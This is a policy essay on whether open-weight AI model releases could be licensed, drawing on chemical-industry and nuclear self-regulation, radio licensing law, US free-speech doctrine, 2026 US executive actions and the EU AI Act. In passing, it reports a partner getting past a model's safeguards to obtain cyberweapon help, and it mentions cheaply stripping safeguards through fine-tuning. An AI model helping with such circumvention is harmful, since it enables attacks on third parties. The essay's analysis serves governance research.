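Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for longer than AI companies have. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after disasters such as the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but set no targets. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

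In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution was normal for its size and type of production.

Companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. Members then reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant, but the method had few changes in membership to draw on. None of the comparisons showed that members improved faster, even though the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by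 nearly half.

King and Lenox suggest the programme worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not easily tell members apart, so a poor performer could share the programme's good name without doing the work. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and therefore looked dirtier than they were.

American nuclear operators took a stricter approach after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. Experts from INPO and other power companies inspect every American reactor about every two years, and chief executives hear the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

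Some members resisted for the first five years, until a review by senior executives strengthened INPO's authority. According to a presentation published by the research institute CSIS, if a plant does not improve, INPO can now go to the company's board and press for new leadership or even a shutdown. Its ratings also affect what the plant pays for insurance. King and Lenox add that INPO has twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

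Nuclear operators also share one another's losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. The nuclear commentator Devanney calls the plants "the effective insurers of each other" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

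| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Visiting experts from INPO and other plants | Mostly the companies; outsiders read what they publish |
| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure on the board, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Mainly bad publicity |
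| What members share | A reputation | A reputation and the cost of accidents | A reputation |

The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and much of the praise comes from the industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's detailed history, credits self-regulation with a "surprising success". But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's share of the improvement is hard to isolate. Operators could also share lessons easily because regulation limited competition between them, whereas AI companies compete much more fiercely.

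A shared insurance fund could give AI publishers some of the same incentives. Suppose ten publishers agree to split the cost of any successful claim over one of their models. If a careless member has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, that member costs each of the ten an average of $10 million a year. The other nine would have good reason to pay for inspections. The fund would work only if victims could trace harm to a particular model, and a careless publisher might refuse to join unless the law or its customers required it.

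### Whether a licence fits companies better than hobbyists

Companies have stronger reasons than hobbyists to break a rule. A developer that delays a release by a month can lose customers, while an amateur who waits a month to go on the air loses only some enjoyment. Companies can also treat fines as a business expense. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. A company that has just reached K2.5's threshold of $20 million a month earns $1 million in a day and a half.

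On the other hand, the few publishers of the strongest open-weight models have offices, bank accounts, business customers and often insurers, any of which can make a sanction effective. An amateur whose licence is suspended loses a hobby, and may keep transmitting without a call sign. A company that lost its release licence would find it much harder to publish its next model quietly, because it needs customers to know about the model.

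A regulator can also inspect a company in ways that would be intrusive in a private home. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to unpublished information so they can check developers' safety claims. The proposal also covers companies that substantially extend an existing frontier model through further training, so it could apply to businesses that do what Cursor did as well as to the original publishers.

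In September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the main Chinese publishers of AI models signed. Because the commitment is only morally binding, the government can do little if a company changes its mind, whereas the FCC could have refused to certify LTE-U equipment.

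A licence therefore looks better suited to large publishers than to hobbyists, but only if it comes with outside inspections and a credible threat of suspension. Without them, it could become just a badge, like membership of Responsible Care, and careless companies would gain the most from holding it.

### Two ways to test whether norms bind

Researchers could compare signatories of the September commitment with other publishers, as King and Lenox compared members with non-members. An independent laboratory could test open-weight models that both groups released in the year before the commitment and the year after, measuring, for example, how much further training it takes to remove each model's safeguards. The results would not depend on what companies write about their models. If signatories improved no faster than the others, the commitment probably changed little. With so few companies,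 one unusual release could distort the result, so researchers would have to repeat the tests for several years.

Researchers could run an experiment on the businesses and developers who use open weights. Lawyers would identify 3,000 software projects that clearly omit terms they are required to pass on, and the researchers would divide the projects at random into three groups. Owners in the first group would receive no notice, those in the second would get a polite notice like those that ARRL sends to amateurs, and those in the third would get the same notice with a warning that GitHub would remove the project if they did not correct it within a month.

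Suppose 5% of the first group corrected the omission anyway. If 60% of each of the other two groups did so, most developers had presumably not known about the duty, and voluntary norms would mainly need someone to send reminders. If only 10% corrected it after the polite notice but 60% did after the warning, developers would be responding to the penalty, and a voluntary code for open weights would need a penalty too.

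## Whether a release licence would be lawful and hold across borders

Only a government can impose a legal penalty on a company for publishing weights without permission, and an American company would probably challenge that penalty in court. Courts upheld radio licensing against such challenges decades ago, for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI models.

### Why courts accept radio licences

In 1943 the broadcaster NBC asked the Supreme Court to strike down FCC rules on how networks dealt with their stations, arguing, among other things, that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the FCC had to choose among applicants and could refuse a licence in the public interest.

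The Court relied on scarcity again in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on an author, and the Court upheld the FCC's order to give him airtime to reply. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Critics of the scarcity argument point out that technology has since made room for many more stations, but the Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

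Scarcity explains amateur licences less well than broadcast licences, because the FCC doesn't limit the number of amateurs. Interference explains them better, because one careless operator can drown out many others. A licence therefore protects other operators' speech as well as restricting the licence holder's. The Communications Act also forbids the FCC from censoring what stations transmit.

Neither reason applies to weights, since copying a model doesn't use it up and running it doesn't disturb anyone else's copy. The Supreme Court declined to extend its broadcasting rule to cable television in 1994 because cable signals don't interfere with one another. It declined to extend the rule to the internet in 1997 because it did not consider the internet scarce. A government would therefore have to justify a release licence by the danger of the model. Danger is enough to justify licensing explosives,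 but it may not be enough for weights, because weights might count as speech.

### Whether weights are speech

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal appeals court treated its source code, which people write and read, as speech, but did not extend that protection to object code, which computers run. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that model weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and even specialists largely cannot explain how the numbers produce an answer. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages and teach them in universities.

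The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another.

Lawfare, a legal publication, has also published the opposite argument, that language models are "pure speech" because of what they contain and how developers make them. On that view, a restriction would have to pass the strictest test that courts apply. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that freedom of expression requires access to the tools themselves, an argument that does not depend on weights being speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though ink and paper are not speech. Mark and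 Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, so users might challenge a licence even if publishers could not.

A position between these two seems most likely to prevail. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues against treating a model's outputs as messages from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. The table gives the usual legal tests, with an inferred result for a release licence.

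| If courts treat weights as | The government must show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a machine | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The licence survives |
| Speech, restricted because of what the file can do | An important aim, and a burden not much greater than necessary | It depends on the evidence of danger and on exemptions for weaker models |
| Speech, restricted because of its content | A compelling aim that no milder rule could achieve | The licence fails, except perhaps for the gravest dangers |

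A 2001 case supports the second row. A magazine had posted a program online that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A model that writes working exploits also does something when a person runs it. But Congress had passed a law against programs that remove copy protection, and it has passed none against dangerous weights.

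### Safeguards that a licence would need

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. They allow some permit systems with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring cinemas to submit films to a state board. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, must go to court to block a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the applicant.

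Mark and Scher believe that a release licence could survive as an administrative restraint of this kind, even if the First Amendment covers AI development. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licence. This is sensible because most of those protections would improve a licence even if weights are not speech. Publishers would know which tests to pass and how long they had to wait, and a judge could correct a regulator who favoured one company.

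Deadlines for licensing decisions are harder to reconcile with safety for AI models than for films. A court can still stop later screenings if a film opens because the film board ran out of time, but nobody can undo the mistake if a company publishes dangerous weights because the regulator did. A law could let the regulator ask a judge for a short extension when early tests suggest a grave danger, but not let it delay a model indefinitely by leaving an application unanswered.

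The licence should also exclude research papers. Mark and Scher distinguish the licence from a system for classifying AI research, which courts would presume to be unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Even a duty to publish information could face a legal challenge. The AI company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to Lawfare. The case is now on appeal.

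Free speech may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a statute. Congress gave the FCC power over radio, but no agency has comparable power over model weights. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that a licence would need new legislation. The law would also have to specify when a developer acquires a legal right in a model, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking such a right away. Mark (2025) describes the analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point for future work.

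### What Washington did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

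The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, on 12 June, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a cyberweapon. Anthropic said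 that the tester had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The letter relied on export law, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says Commerce had never before claimed authority over an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, or treated access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether such access is an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights, and Commerce had earlier explained that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban applied to all foreigners.

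Export law would fit weights better, since a company that sends them abroad does hand over the technology. But the rules exempt software that its publisher has distributed widely, and in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put weights on the control list. To use export law to stop a release, Commerce would therefore have to act before publication, and would probably need a new rule or another letter like Anthropic's.

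No court decided whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June. Later that month Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its case after foreign customers regained access to the models.

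### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. Axios had reported a clause protecting open models after their release, which would not by itself stop the government from reviewing them beforehand. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a broader exemption for open-weight models made by American companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies that join may share their models with foreign governments.

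*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

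The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had refused a request.

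The think tank opposes the Trump administration on many issues, but its account of how the pressure works is convincing. That account applies to closed models, though. An American company that publishes weights apparently needs nobody's approval, formally or in practice. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override whenever a president restricts any model, including an open-weight one.

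Amateurs can read every rule in Part 97 and every question that might appear on the exam. If a framework is secret, publishers can't learn from it what is expected of them, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it fairly. If Congress created a release licence, publishing its tests would matter as much as setting the right thresholds. Some biological and hacking tests would have to stay secret, but the law could still define the abilities they measure and the score that blocks a release.

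### The European Union's rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act applies directly to publishers of weights. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source publishers are exempt from most of the documentation but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

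The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. A model with 60 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. Its publisher must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

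A model doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free to download. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a licence is not open-source if it restricts users above a certain size or requires them to obtain a separate commercial licence. K3's terms for large hosting companies would probably disqualify it.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor's Composer 2 would easily exceed that threshold, since Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as training the base model. Someone who spends $200 removing a large model's safeguards would fall far below it. The rule therefore exempts thousands of harmless derivatives, but also the cheapest way to make a model more dangerous.

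Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require permission before publication, so it does not create a release licence. A withdrawal order can't recall downloaded copies, but the threat of a fine gives a company with European customers a reason to test a model before releasing it.

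### Radio's treaty and the lack of one for AI

Radio signals cross borders, so governments have regulated them by treaty for more than a century. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which bind its member states, require governments to check that amateurs are competent. The ITU also recommends minimum subjects for the examinations and assigns each country its own opening characters for call signs, so a listener in Brazil can tell that a station whose call sign begins with W holds an American licence.

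Each country issues its own amateur radio licences and decides whether to accept foreign ones. Under a European agreement that the United States has joined, an American citizen with an Amateur Extra licence can transmit in participating countries for up to three months without another examination. A General licence gives only novice privileges, and only in countries that recognise them, while a Technician licence gives none. A separate certificate helps Europeans who move abroad get a permanent licence. Countries outside these arrangements can sign agreements with each other or make visitors apply for a local permit.

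The ITU has no police force and cannot fine an amateur. Countries follow its rules mainly because each wants its neighbours to control interference. A country that ignored the rules would risk interference with its own ships, aircraft and broadcasters.

Nothing similar exists for releasing AI models. In July 2026 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China, adopted the Chengdu Statement. APEC's commitments are not binding, so the statement cannot oblige a member to test a model, stop a release or recognise another member's licence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it sets no common test for publishing weights.

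Countries also have less reason to restrain one another than they do with radio. A government that allows a dangerous release may gain users and influence abroad while much of the harm falls on other countries. A country might protect itself by jamming a neighbour's broadcasts, but publishing a dangerous model of its own in retaliation would not protect it.

### A national licence and foreign models

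An American release licence would bind American publishers, but the strongest open weights at the end of 2026 are Chinese. If Amazon had to wait three months for a licence while Moonshot published freely, American users would probably switch to Moonshot's model, and attackers could too. The licence would still reduce risk if the American model were the more dangerous of the two. Otherwise, the government would also have to restrict foreign models through hosting companies, model hubs or rules for its own contractors.

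A panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou describes the American response by October as mainly procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic competitors. The Entity List would also be poorly suited to controlling open-weight models, since it mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and someone downloading a public file sends the company almost nothing.

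A direct ban on downloads would raise the free-speech problem again. As a company in China, Moonshot has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. In January 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A restriction on foreign models would therefore be legally safer if Congress enacted it and based it on a specific security threat.

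Other countries might object even to a lawful American ban. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. The Fable order, made in Washington, cut off customers in allied countries from a closed model overnight. A hospital in Kenya that has downloaded an open model, by contrast, can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. If those two governments controlled which weights anyone could publish, countries without a frontier laboratory would depend on them for every new model.

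Sovereignty can also justify restrictions, because a country has an interest in avoiding attacks made possible by a release it had no say in. Amateur radio reconciles these interests by setting common minimum standards and leaving licensing to each government. For AI, governments could recognise one another's safety tests without accepting one another's decisions. Kenya could then rely on a British evaluation of a model and still decide for itself whether local companies may host it.

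### A court ruling and an agreement with China

Courts could settle whether weights are speech in a dispute over a real release, for example if Congress passed a licensing law and a company sued after the regulator blocked its model. Dean Ball, who helped propose regulating AI developers as organisations, expects courts to decide the main questions raised by the Fable order. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he also asks who outside the laboratories would have the right to sue. A university that used open weights for research might be well placed to sue, since it could show what it had lost without defending a company's profits.

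The judges could avoid the speech question by ruling that the agency lacked authority, as they might have done in Legion's case. A clear ruling on speech would affect the design of a licence more than whether one could exist. If the Supreme Court held that weights were only instructions for a machine, Congress would be much freer to choose the licence's tests and deadlines. If it held that they were speech, Congress could probably still require a licence for a narrow group of very dangerous models, provided the agency decided quickly and a judge could review its decision.

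An American ruling would not bind a publisher in Beijing, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. It could start with one danger that both governments fear, such as models that help people make biological weapons. Under its own law, each government would run an agreed test before release and refuse permission for any model that scored above a set limit. China's draft export controls already give its officials a way to block some releases, while the United States would need a statute.

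The two governments could check part of the bargain without inspecting each other's laboratories, because either could download a newly published model and test it. They would still have to agree on the test, and this would be hard because the American benchmark for hacking is classified and some biological tests would also have to stay secret. The governments could begin by separately testing the same ten published models and exchanging only the scores. If the scores mostly agreed, they could negotiate a limit. The first proof that the limit worked would come when one government blocked a model that its own companies wanted to publish.
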